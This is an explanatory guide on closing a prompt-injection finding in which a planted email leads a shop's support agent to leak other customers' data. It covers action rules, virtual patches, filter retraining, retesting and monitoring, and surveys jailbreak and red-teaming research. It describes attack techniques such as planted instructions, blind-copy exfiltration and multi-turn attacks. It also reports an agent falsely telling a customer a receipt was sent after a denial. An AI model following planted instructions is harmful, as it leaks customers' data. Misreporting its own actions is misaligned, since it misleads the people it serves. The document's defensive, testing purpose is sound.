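The usual objection to action rules is that people have to write them and often get them wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Progent's tools catch some mistakes, such as overlapping conditions, and it can also use a model to write the rules. But the paper warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen them. Progent's solver would detect that change as an expansion, so the danger is greatest when nobody reviews expansions.

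A small mistake can undo a rule. Suppose an engineer at the shop checks that the recipient *contains* the customer's address instead of *equalling* it. If the customer is ann@example.com, an attacker who registers joann@example.com will pass the check every time, however well the model behaves. Because the check always fails in this way, one hand-made call with the longer address is enough to expose the mistake.

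The work of writing rules depends mainly on how varied the agent's tasks are. The shop has three tools and one kind of customer, and its rule fits on half a page. Most of the effort goes into exceptions such as gift returns, which the shop would have to decide about even if people answered all the email. An assistant that handles anything its owner asks has no short list of permitted actions, so generated rules or data tracking may be worth the extra complexity.

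The shop may not need new software either. Many companies already control access with policy languages such as Cedar or those built into Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Shi, He and colleagues argue that these languages don't suit agents, whose permissions need to change during a task. That is a good reason to build something like Progent for a general assistant, but the support agent's permissions depend only on the verified customer and the open order. Both stay the same for the whole ticket, so an ordinary access-control language should be able to express these permissions.

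Even a perfect rule can't prevent harm that consists only of text. Progent doesn't address attacks on what an agent writes, or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. If the shop's agent emails a customer to promise a discount that doesn't exist, the rule allows the email because it goes to the right address and contains no one else's data. A filter or an employee might catch the promise.

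## Turning one finding into a rule in production

The support agent's rule will apply to about 2,000 emails a day, and nobody has yet compared it with what customers ask for. If the shop switches it on for everyone at once, customers will discover its mistakes, but testing it for a month first gives an attacker another month to use the leak. Security teams have faced this choice with ordinary websites for years, and much of their procedure applies here.

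### Virtual patches

According to *WAF Virtual Patching Challenge*, the makers of intrusion prevention systems, which look for attacks in network traffic, coined the term "virtual patching". The term later became associated with web application firewalls (WAFs), which inspect requests to a website and can block them. A virtual patch leaves the flaw in the website's code but stops the attack from reaching it.

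OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* says that fixing the code is the best answer, but that a company may be unable to do so soon. Its developers may be busy, or the software may belong to someone else, as the shop's model does. A virtual patch doesn't have to delay the repair, because different people can work on the two at the same time.

One of OWASP's examples is a WordPress shopping-cart plug-in that is open to SQL injection. A page of the plug-in expects an ID number and passes whatever it receives to the database. The published attack adds a quotation mark and part of a database command after the number. A virtual patch could either block quotation marks in that field or allow only digits. Blocking quotation marks is quicker to set up, but an attacker is more likely to find a way around it. OWASP also warns against blocking only the exact text in a tester's report, because such a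 block soon loses most of its value.

The shop's rule works like the patch that allows only digits, since it lists what the agent may do and denies everything else. Its line on order lookups is a virtual patch, because the lookup itself would still return any customer's records to another program. The line on email recipients is a permanent control, since the email tool has no flaw to repair.

### From the planted email to a tested rule

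| Step | What the shop does | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| State the forbidden outcome | Describes the harm so that someone can check for it in the tool log | Whether the teams agree on what counts as a leak |
| Generate variants | Rewrites the attack in many ways | How far the problem extends beyond one email |
| Choose a filter or an action rule | Lists the facts needed for a decision | Whether ordinary code can decide |
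| Replay recorded traffic | Runs past tool calls through the check | Which earlier requests it would have blocked |
| Run in shadow mode | Logs the decisions on live tickets without blocking | Faults that appear only with live data |
| Enforce for a small share of customers | Blocks calls on their tickets | How the agent and the customers react to a refusal |
| Enforce for everyone | Names an owner, a rollback and an expiry date | Rare mistakes |

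The shop's rule is that while the agent handles one customer's ticket, no tool call may return or send another customer's name, address or purchases. The rule specifies the forbidden outcome rather than the wording of the email, so it also covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

The counts from here on are invented. The shop has a language model write 300 variants of the red team's email, varying the language, the cover story, the victim and how the data should be sent out, for example in a blind copy. The shop also collects legitimate emails on the same subjects, such as customers asking for their own order history. On a test copy of the agent, 96 of the 300 attacks lead to at least one forbidden call.

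The decision depends on who the customer is, whose order it is and where the email is going. The shop has all of this in its own records, so it chooses an action rule. The rule denies the forbidden calls in all 96 runs.

The engineers then replay the tool calls from the last 14 days, which cover 28,000 tickets, without running the model. The rule would have denied a call in 310 tickets, and an employee reads them all. In 30 of them, the customer had since changed their email address, so the replay compared an old message with the new address. The engineers correct the replay to use the address on file at the time. In the other 280, the customer had asked for a receipt at a second address.

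### The receipt at a second address

The 280 tickets in 14 days come to 20 a day, and most are from customers who want the receipt sent to their employer's accounts department. When the engineers wrote the rule, they had pictured a customer who wants a receipt sent to their sister and can forward it instead. The shop decides that the rule has to allow sending receipts to an employer's accounts department.

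The shop's correction is to let customers add a second address on their account page, and to email a confirmation link to the address already on file. Someone who briefly gets into Maria's account then can't add an address without access to her mailbox too. Allowing any address the customer mentions in the email would be easier, but a planted instruction also mentions an address, and the shop wants the recipient check as a second barrier in case someone gets past the identity check.

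The agent gets a new tool for sending receipts, and the rule gets a new entry before its final line:

```
if call.tool == "send_receipt":
    if call.order == order and call.recipient in customer.confirmed_addresses:
        return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The model chooses only the order and the address. The shop's code writes the receipt from the order record, so a planted instruction can't add anything to the receipt. The rule for ordinary emails stays as strict as before.

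A replay can't test this correction, because no customer had a confirmed second address when the shop recorded the traffic. The shop therefore runs the corrected rule in shadow mode for a week. The interim block from the red team's report stays in place, so employees still read every email to an unfamiliar address before it goes out. The engineers can then compare the rule's decisions with the employees' decisions.

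There are 14,000 tickets that week, and 140 customers ask for a receipt at a second address. The rule would allow 119 of these receipts and deny 21, because those customers haven't confirmed the address. On six other tickets, the order system responds too slowly and the check crashes. Once the rule is in force, a crash like this might let the call through, so the engineers make the check hold the call whenever it can't reach a decision.

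The shop then enforces the rule for 10% of customers and keeps the interim block for the rest. It selects customers by account, so that each customer's treatment stays the same from one message to the next. In a week, the 10% send 1,400 tickets and the rule denies two receipts. After one denial, the agent still tells the customer that the receipt is on its way. The engineers couldn't have seen this in shadow mode because the agent never received a refusal there. They now have the shop's own code send a fixed message that explains how to confirm an address.

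A trial of this size is good at finding frequent problems. If the rule wrongly blocked one ticket in 2,000, the chance of seeing no wrong block in 1,400 tickets would be

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

At full volume, the same fault would affect about one customer a day, so the shop has the support-software team keep reading the denials after the rule goes live for everyone. The shop expects about three denied receipts a day. If more than ten of a day's denied requests are legitimate, the team switches the rule off, which restores the interim block so that the agent is still protected.

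The orders team has 90 days, until the expiry date, to show that the lookup itself refuses the red team's direct call. If it does, the shop can remove the line on lookups or keep it as a second barrier. The rule shouldn't switch itself off on that date, because the leak would reopen if the repair were late. OWASP recommends regular reviews of whether a virtual patch is still needed. Its cheat sheet also reports anecdotally that many people keep theirs after the repair because the patch identifies and logs attacks better than the application does.

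The release takes more than two weeks, which is acceptable only because the interim block was in place from the first day. For virtual patches, OWASP likewise prefers halving the exposure in ten minutes to removing it in two days. It also advises companies to agree on a faster approval process in advance, since the usual review of a software change may take too long.

### Why many firewalls only watch

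The Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026) describes a survey in which only 17% of organisations currently set their web application firewalls to block application-layer attacks automatically. Most of the others use more cautious settings, such as blocking only well-understood patterns, sending alerts or just keeping logs. However, 73% of organisations would likely adopt controls that reliably block attacks on live applications with minimal false positives.

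The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices for cloud computing, surveyed 902 IT and security professionals, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2026). Miggo Security sponsored the survey. It sells virtual patching, so it benefits if readers conclude that companies want more of it.

The 73% is weak evidence of demand because the question assumes a control that reliably blocks attacks and hardly ever makes a mistake. Such a control is difficult to build, and few security managers would turn it down. The 17% is more informative because it describes what organisations do now, though it is self-reported.

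The respondents' main problem with WAFs was that the firewalls lacked the application-level context to block safely, followed by fear of disrupting important business functions. A firewall in front of the shop's website would also lack that context, because it can't see the order records that the action rule checks. The fear of disruption is a good reason to use replay and shadow mode, which let the shop measure how much disruption a rule would cause before enforcing it.

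The survey is less convincing on how much a faster response helps. Miggo's chief executive argues that the time between discovery and repair is the main danger. Among organisations that take four to seven days to fix serious flaws in live systems, 97% had an incident involving a known vulnerability, compared with 64% of those that take one to three days. But the rate rises again to 77% for those that take less than 24 hours, according to the press release, *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026). Only 9% of respondents, or about 80 people, were in this fastest group, and some may have become fast because of an incident.

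### Learning a filter from a few examples

If the shop had needed a filter, it would have had to train one on examples, not just write down the forbidden outcome, but a red-team test may produce only one or two successful attacks to use as examples.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough in *Rapid Response*. They started with a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak techniques. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per technique, each aimed at a different harmful request. They used the imitations and harmless queries to build five defences, including a set of text patterns and a retrained version of Meta's Llama Guard 2.

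The retrained filter worked best. Given one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that weren't in its training data. For instance, the filter was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Both figures are averages over three models that used the filter, including GPT-4o.

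The text patterns were also effective against attacks of the same kind, but much less effective against the altered versions. This fits OWASP's warning about patches that match one exploit too closely.

The experiment also supports generating many imitations of each attack technique. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 imitations per technique, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

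All five defences refused more harmless queries than before, though the retrained filter refused very few more. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the filter's training queries came from the same public collection as the test queries.

The main weakness is that the altered attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can keep trying against the new filter, and one who knows how the defence learns might design attacks around it. Someone also has to notice the first successful jailbreak, and the response comes too late to undo the harm. At the shop, a filter that learned from the first real leak would protect the next customer but not Maria. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the defence better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single output does serious damage.

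### Later work on filters that keep learning

Anthropic, where some of the *Rapid Response* researchers worked, had made this kind of response part of its safeguards by May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust its filters to a new jailbreak within one to ten days. Responding to an attack that exposes a more basic weakness could take weeks or months, because it may need a new kind of defence.

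*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is another attempt to automate the discovery of new attacks. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Their filter measures how far each message is from the filter's training data. If the distance is large, it treats the message as a possible new jailbreak and updates a small part of its network. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, and it still had an F1 score of 85% on familiar kinds of messages.

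This approach depends on attacks looking unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats, two of which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. The detector didn't flag either of those two, so the filter never learned them. A planted instruction in a polite customer email could go unnoticed for the same reason.

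Ming and colleagues describe their own system, which has been updating a commercial filter from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. The company's security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples, and the system drops many that the current filter already handles easily. In the gambling round, the harmless samples included requests for content that discourages gambling, so the filter wouldn't learn to block the whole subject.

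The new filter goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on F1 for the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new data. If it scores in between, or loses more than 5 points on an earlier threat, the system runs another round of training. After two failures, a person takes over. Each version starts from the same base model, so Sangfor can discard a bad one without keeping any of its effects.

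According to Ming and colleagues, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old manual process. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models that write the training data have little material.

On the gambling test set, the share of harmful conversations detected rose from 43% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones flagged fell from 18% to 1.5%. Flagging 1.5% of the shop's mail would still mean 30 emails a day. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges so far.

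Some of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, so these are the makers' own measurements. Others can check the filter's detection against the paper's published test sets, but checking the times and the 14 out of 15 result would require access to Sangfor's records.

Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation at the start because without it an attacker could send traffic designed to mistrain the filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks both inputs and outputs. When the input check misses a jailbreak that the output check catches, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for a later update. This takes little effort, but the system collects no example when an attack gets past both checks, as the shop's leak might.

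### Products that turn findings into rules

OWASP's cheat sheet already mentions scripts that convert a scanner's report into firewall rules. Several companies now sell something similar for language models.

The red-team reports from Palo Alto Networks match each category of risk with a recommended filter setting, such as turning on prompt-injection protection. The customer then creates the security profile and attaches it by hand. The recommendations save some searching through menus, but they are too general to show the shop that it should compare the recipient with the address on the order.

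F5, which sells web firewalls among other products, goes further with AI Remediate. F5 (2026) says the product builds filters from the attack prompts that succeeded, then tests and tunes them before deployment. Its example is a shipping company worried that customers could extract advice on evading sanctions. Customers can read and edit the filters, and a person has to approve each one before it takes effect. On its product page, F5 promises protection in "hours, not weeks".

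In November 2026 Mindgard (2026) announced a more automatic arrangement, in which its testing platform can send findings, code fixes and filter rules to a customer's "guardian agents", AI agents that protect the customer's other systems. These agents can then make the changes using the access they already have, including access to source code. Mindgard presents this as safer because its own software never needs that access. But a finding contains a working attack, so an agent that can rewrite the shop's code would be reading text designed to manipulate agents. The shop would want the same limits on this agent as on the one that answers its email.

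None of the three descriptions gives a success rate, a false positive rate or a measured repair time. F5 says customers will get before-and-after figures, but its announcement contains none. No one appears to have independently measured any of these products. The Sangfor results suggest that findings can be turned into filter rules quickly, but those results come from a different system and from people with a stake in it.

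### Buying the test and the remedy from one company

A company that sells both red-teaming and filters has a reason to find problems that its own filter can block. It would have a reason to report the shop's leak as "prompt injection" and recommend a filter. It would earn less from reporting the missing check in the order lookup, since the orders team can add that check without buying anything. The company also has a reason to retest with attacks that its filter was trained on, which would make almost any filter look good.

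The argument for a single supplier is that it saves work. Airia's *How to Turn AI Red Teaming Results into Better Enterprise AI Guardrails* (2026) argues that security teams often can't configure the filters, while the engineers who can may not understand the attack. Findings then go back and forth between them, and the engineers may block only the documented attack. Airia also sells a combined platform, but the problem it describes is real, and the shop could easily run into it with three teams and an outside model.

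The saving is probably smaller than advertised. In the invented example of 30 findings, draft rules saved 60 hours, but estimating side effects and testing the fixes still took 120. A product could take over some of that testing, but no supplier knows in advance that 20 of the shop's customers a day want a receipt sent to a second address. The shop found that in its own traffic, and an employee had to read the tickets to understand it.

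The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to divide the work, but not necessarily to refuse the product. The shop could let one supplier run the attacks and draft the rules, as long as the closing test comes from someone who doesn't profit from the result. The shop should also ask the supplier to list the findings its product can't block and to name a fix outside the product for each. For this leak, that list should include the order lookup.

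## Testing whether the fix holds

Ten weeks after the red team's report, the shop's action rule covers every ticket, and the orders team says the lookup now returns only the verified customer's orders. Sending the planted email again would be the quickest check, but it would only show whether that one email still works. The shop also needs to know whether other attacks work and whether customers still get answers.

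| Test | What the shop does | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the original attack | Repeats the red team's email and its direct call to the lookup | The fix is live and covers the reported case | Another wording or route may work |
| Unseen variants | Sends attacks that nobody used while building the fix | The fix works beyond the examples its builders had | Attackers may use techniques missing from the variants |
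| Fresh attempt | Shows a tester how the fix works and sets a time limit | A skilled person who knew the defence found no way past it in that time | Someone with more time or a better idea may |
| Legitimate work | Runs ordinary tickets through the agent | The fix hasn't broken the requests in the sample | Rare requests may fail |

### Repeating and varying the attack

The replay mostly catches mistakes in deployment, such as a repair that never reached the live system. The testers have to check the shop's two barriers separately, because if the action rule denies a request before it reaches the lookup, the test passes even if the orders team has changed nothing. They should switch the rule off in a test copy and call the lookup directly. Then they can switch the rule back on and test it with the old lookup in place.

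The engineers checked the rule against 300 variants before release, so it should stop those. The retest needs new variants written after the fix is final, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the old ones.

A large set of attacks can be less varied than its size suggests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, a small model. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods not used in training. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11. With so few tasks, the gap could be chance, but training on the larger collection also gave worse results in three of the four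 set-ups the researchers tried.

They think this happens because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. The shop should therefore count the techniques its variants cover, such as a false claim of authority or a claim that the agent has already finished its task, and give less weight to the number of emails.

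### A tester who knows the fix

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to them. The experiment with the two attack tools suggests the same. The researchers' defence, PIPETTE, let through less than 0.5% of ready-made attacks on the AgentDojo tests, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

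The shop's tester should read the rule and the new lookup code before starting. The tester might then register an address that contains another customer's address, try to confirm a second address on someone else's account, or ask for Maria's orders in a gift-return ticket. Most real attackers won't have the code, so this test is stricter than most attacks. But anyone can work out roughly what the rule allows by sending emails and reading the replies.

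The tester should also record the number of attempts. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### Ordinary tickets

OWASP AI Exchange recommends also testing for correct behaviour in harmless situations, including whether detection tools raise too many false alarms. The shop's sample should include gift returns and receipts sent to a second address, because earlier versions of the rule would have blocked both.

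The test should also include tickets that contain both a genuine request and hostile text. A customer might forward a scam email that claims to come from the shop and ask whether it's real. The agent should answer the question and ignore the scam's instructions. Some defences fail this kind of test. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needs. Under one attack it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, so a tester who measured only the attack success rate would have preferred it, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

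### How much a clean retest proves

Suppose the shop sends the original email 40 times and sees no leak. If each email leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%. For *n* clean runs,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Forty runs without a leak give an upper bound of about 7% on the leak rate. If the true rate were any higher, the shop would have seen at least one leak more than 95% of the time. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The Wilson interval has a higher upper limit, about 9%, because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% of the error above the limit.

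| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a leak in 20 emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Forty clean runs show that something has changed, since at the old leak rate of 35% the chance of seeing no leaks would be about 1 in 30 million. But if the fix had only lowered the rate to 5%, the shop would still see 40 clean runs about 13% of the time.

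The bound covers only the attacks that the testers sampled. Sending one email 300 times shows how often that email works, while sending 300 different variants once each shows the average success rate of variants from that source. Suppose one variant in 200 works every time and the rest never work. An attacker who found a working variant could steal data with every email, but the average success rate would be only 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 22% chance of missing every working variant.

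Rewordings weaken the result further. If the 300 variants use only six techniques, and rewording a technique rarely changes whether it works, the test is closer to six trials than to 300. If no attack succeeds in six trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 39%. Even that bound assumes the testers chose the six techniques at random from everything attackers might use, which they can't do because nobody has a complete list.

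The shop also needs to know why each run was clean. Suppose the model proposes a forbidden call in 90 of the 300 new runs and the rule blocks all 90. The other 210 runs show that the model sometimes ignores the attack, but they don't test the rule. One handwritten call for each case, such as a blind copy or a missing customer, tests the rule more directly. The bound is more useful for filters and retrained models, because nobody can predict their decisions by reading them.

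### The closing condition for the support agent

The shop closes the finding when all of these are true:

- With the action rule off, the lookup refuses every direct call for another customer's name, address or purchases.
- With the old lookup in place, the rule denies every hand-made call that would return or send that data.
- With both in place, 40 deliveries of the original email and 300 unseen variants, covering at least ten techniques, leak nothing.
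- A tester who has read the code spends three days on a fresh attempt and gets no other customer's data.
- The agent resolves a sample of ordinary tickets as often as before, including gift returns and receipts to confirmed addresses.
- A manager has accepted in writing that the model still follows some planted instructions.

Another team could reasonably choose numbers other than three days and ten techniques. A single leak fails the test, because a correct lookup and rule would allow none.

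Closing this finding leaves the refund tool untested, so the tool needs its own entry. A finding that only a filter can address, such as the agent promising discounts that don't exist, needs a different closing condition, based on a failure rate that the shop decides beforehand it can tolerate.

### Government testers and repeated rounds

Model developers also have outsiders attack their safeguards, then fix the weaknesses found and let the outsiders try again. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of such work by his team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The team looks for universal jailbreaks. It has worked with most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

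Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, but the team still broke every system. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards. General ability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a deployer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak.

The US institute, CAISI, helped with a similar repair in June 2026 by testing Anthropic's replacement filter before Fable 5 returned. The filter addressed one reported technique, so the test was closer to a retest of that finding than to a general search for weaknesses.

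In spring 2025, the UK institute hosted a public contest to attack AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and broke each model in every category. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The models are old now, but the difference is a good reason to test the shop's agent by sending attacks through its inbox as well as by typing them directly to the model.

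These rounds give a deployer evidence that a developer finds and repairs weaknesses. They don't measure the success rate on the deployer's own product, and a determined attacker could still put in seven hours of work.

### FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

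Every attack then went through up to three rounds in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To reach the third round, it had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests and then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the area in the third round. Testing in rounds saved money because most attacks failed in the first one.

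| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for measurement error to explain, even though the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful responses in a human-checked sample. The zeros are less conclusive. By the formula for clean runs, up to about 0.3% of the random combinations could still work after 1,000 failures. The pool contained more than 100 million combinations, so there could be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

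Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

A company building a public chatbot could use the results to rule out a poorly protected model, at least if dangerous advice is its main concern. The results help the shop much less because the researchers sent requests directly to the models and gave them no tools. They therefore don't show how often an agent would follow instructions in a planted email.

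### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is closer to the shop's problem because one of its 17 benchmarks covers indirect prompt injection. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon least often, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

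Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it collects attacks through public competitions with prizes. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but a deployer can't check whether the scenarios resemble a support inbox.

Scores from different months may not be comparable either. Gray Swan's earlier figure for Opus 5, 2.0% within 15 attempts, comes from a test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By December the tracker's changelog referred to version 2.0 of the prompt-injection benchmark. It would therefore be risky to conclude that Opus 5, at 2.0%, is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%.

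The shop can use the tracker to choose a model. If the model scores 94.3%, the shop should assume that planted instructions will usually work and that its security depends entirely on the rule and the lookup. If the model scores 2.3%, those controls would have fewer attacks to stop, but the shop would still need them because an attacker can send more than 15 emails. The tracker can't reveal a missing check in the shop's own code.

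### Testing again after every change

A regression test repeats an old test after a change to check whether something that used to work has broken. The shop needs these tests because a fix can fail even if nobody edits it. Using attacks designed by an expert, Timm and colleagues found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A company that tested only biology would have thought the upgrade was a clear improvement.

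A model's settings can affect its vulnerability as much as its version does. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests of 15 models in which attackers could continue the conversation after a refusal. These attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode and 43.5% with it, so a deployer that turned reasoning off to save money could make such attacks succeed about twice as often.

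GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% in longer conversations, and the models' ranking changed. The shop's tests should therefore include email threads in which an attacker replies to the agent's answers.

| Change | What it could break | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or setting | How often the model follows planted instructions, and how it reacts to a refusal | The original email, the variants, some email threads and ordinary tickets |
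| New system prompt | The same | The same |
| New tool or wider permission | The assumption that data can leave only by known routes | Hand-made calls to every tool, and a short fresh attempt |
| Change to the order system | The check inside the lookup | The direct call, with the action rule off |
| Change to the action rule | Which calls it allows | All the hand-made calls, and a replay of recent traffic |

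The hand-made calls take seconds and cost almost nothing, so the shop can run them automatically before every release. Tests that run the model are slower and cost money. The shop can run these less often if it requests a dated model version, when the developer offers one, and tests a new version before switching.

Cisco recommends holding back any model if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack has risen by more than three percentage points. That limit is sensible, but a small test can't reliably detect a rise of that size. A tester needs about 750 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 attempts, the shop could detect only a very large change.

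The set of attacks also becomes outdated, because developers may train on published attacks and attackers find new ones. A model can pass the same tests every month while becoming easier to attack in other ways. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reviewing the choice of attacks as well as rerunning them. The shop could add a few new techniques each quarter and keep the old ones to catch fixes that stop working.

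### Watching for renewed attempts

Attackers will also try things that no tester thought of. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should treat security failures as a normal part of running applications built on language models. Any complex software has defects, and they believe that the variability of language models rules out the strong guarantees available for some ordinary code. They see the lack of monitoring that can detect and explain such failures as a major barrier to trustworthy deployment.

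They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches deployed systems and follows a set procedure when something goes wrong. For prompt injection, they propose keeping records wherever outside text enters the application, including the raw prompt, the source of each retrieved document, and a fingerprint that shows whether the document's text has changed. Software would also check tool results for the wrong type of data, unusually long text, or instructions where the application expects only data.

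A delivery note of 3,000 characters in one of the shop's order records is worth checking, since customers usually write a few words. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for imperative phrases, but almost every support email asks someone to do something, so that alert would trigger constantly.

Monitoring is most useful where prevention is uncertain. In the shop's case, the check in the lookup prevents a leak that monitoring could only report, so the repair still comes first. Monitoring then helps with attacks the tests missed and gives the security team a record of what happened.

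The best signal is a denied call. Each denied lookup of a stranger's orders should alert someone. Denied receipts are more common, at about three a day, so a single one means little. Nine in a day is a reasonable threshold for an alert, because if the denials arrive independently, nine or more would happen by chance only about once in 260 days.

The shop also has to test its monitoring. OWASP AI Exchange advises checking that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. Once a month, the security team could send the planted email to the live agent, with a fictitious customer as the victim, and measure how long someone takes to respond.

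### When to reopen the finding

The shop should reopen the finding as soon as any call returns or sends another customer's data, even if the attacker used a new technique. It should also restore the interim block that day and search the logs for earlier cases. A denied attempt isn't a reason to reopen the finding, because it shows the rule working.

A failed regression test on the lookup or the rule should also reopen the finding, even if the other barrier still holds, because the shop closed it on the basis that both worked. If a new model only proposes forbidden calls more often, the team can record the new rate and leave the finding closed, but it should tell the manager who accepted the remaining risk, because the shop now relies more on its code.

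Some changes undermine the original decision before any test fails. A tool for updating customers' addresses would defeat the email rule, so the team should reopen the finding before such a tool goes live. OWASP AI Exchange also suggests keeping attacks whose risk an organisation has accepted, in case circumstances change. At the shop, those might include attacks that only made the agent write something foolish to the attacker. The team would need to reassess them if the agent started posting its answers on a public help page.

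A fraudulent refund would be a new finding, because it has a different forbidden outcome and probably a different owner. A second leak of order data belongs under the original finding's number, where engineers can see what the earlier fix covered and which attacks the testers already tried.
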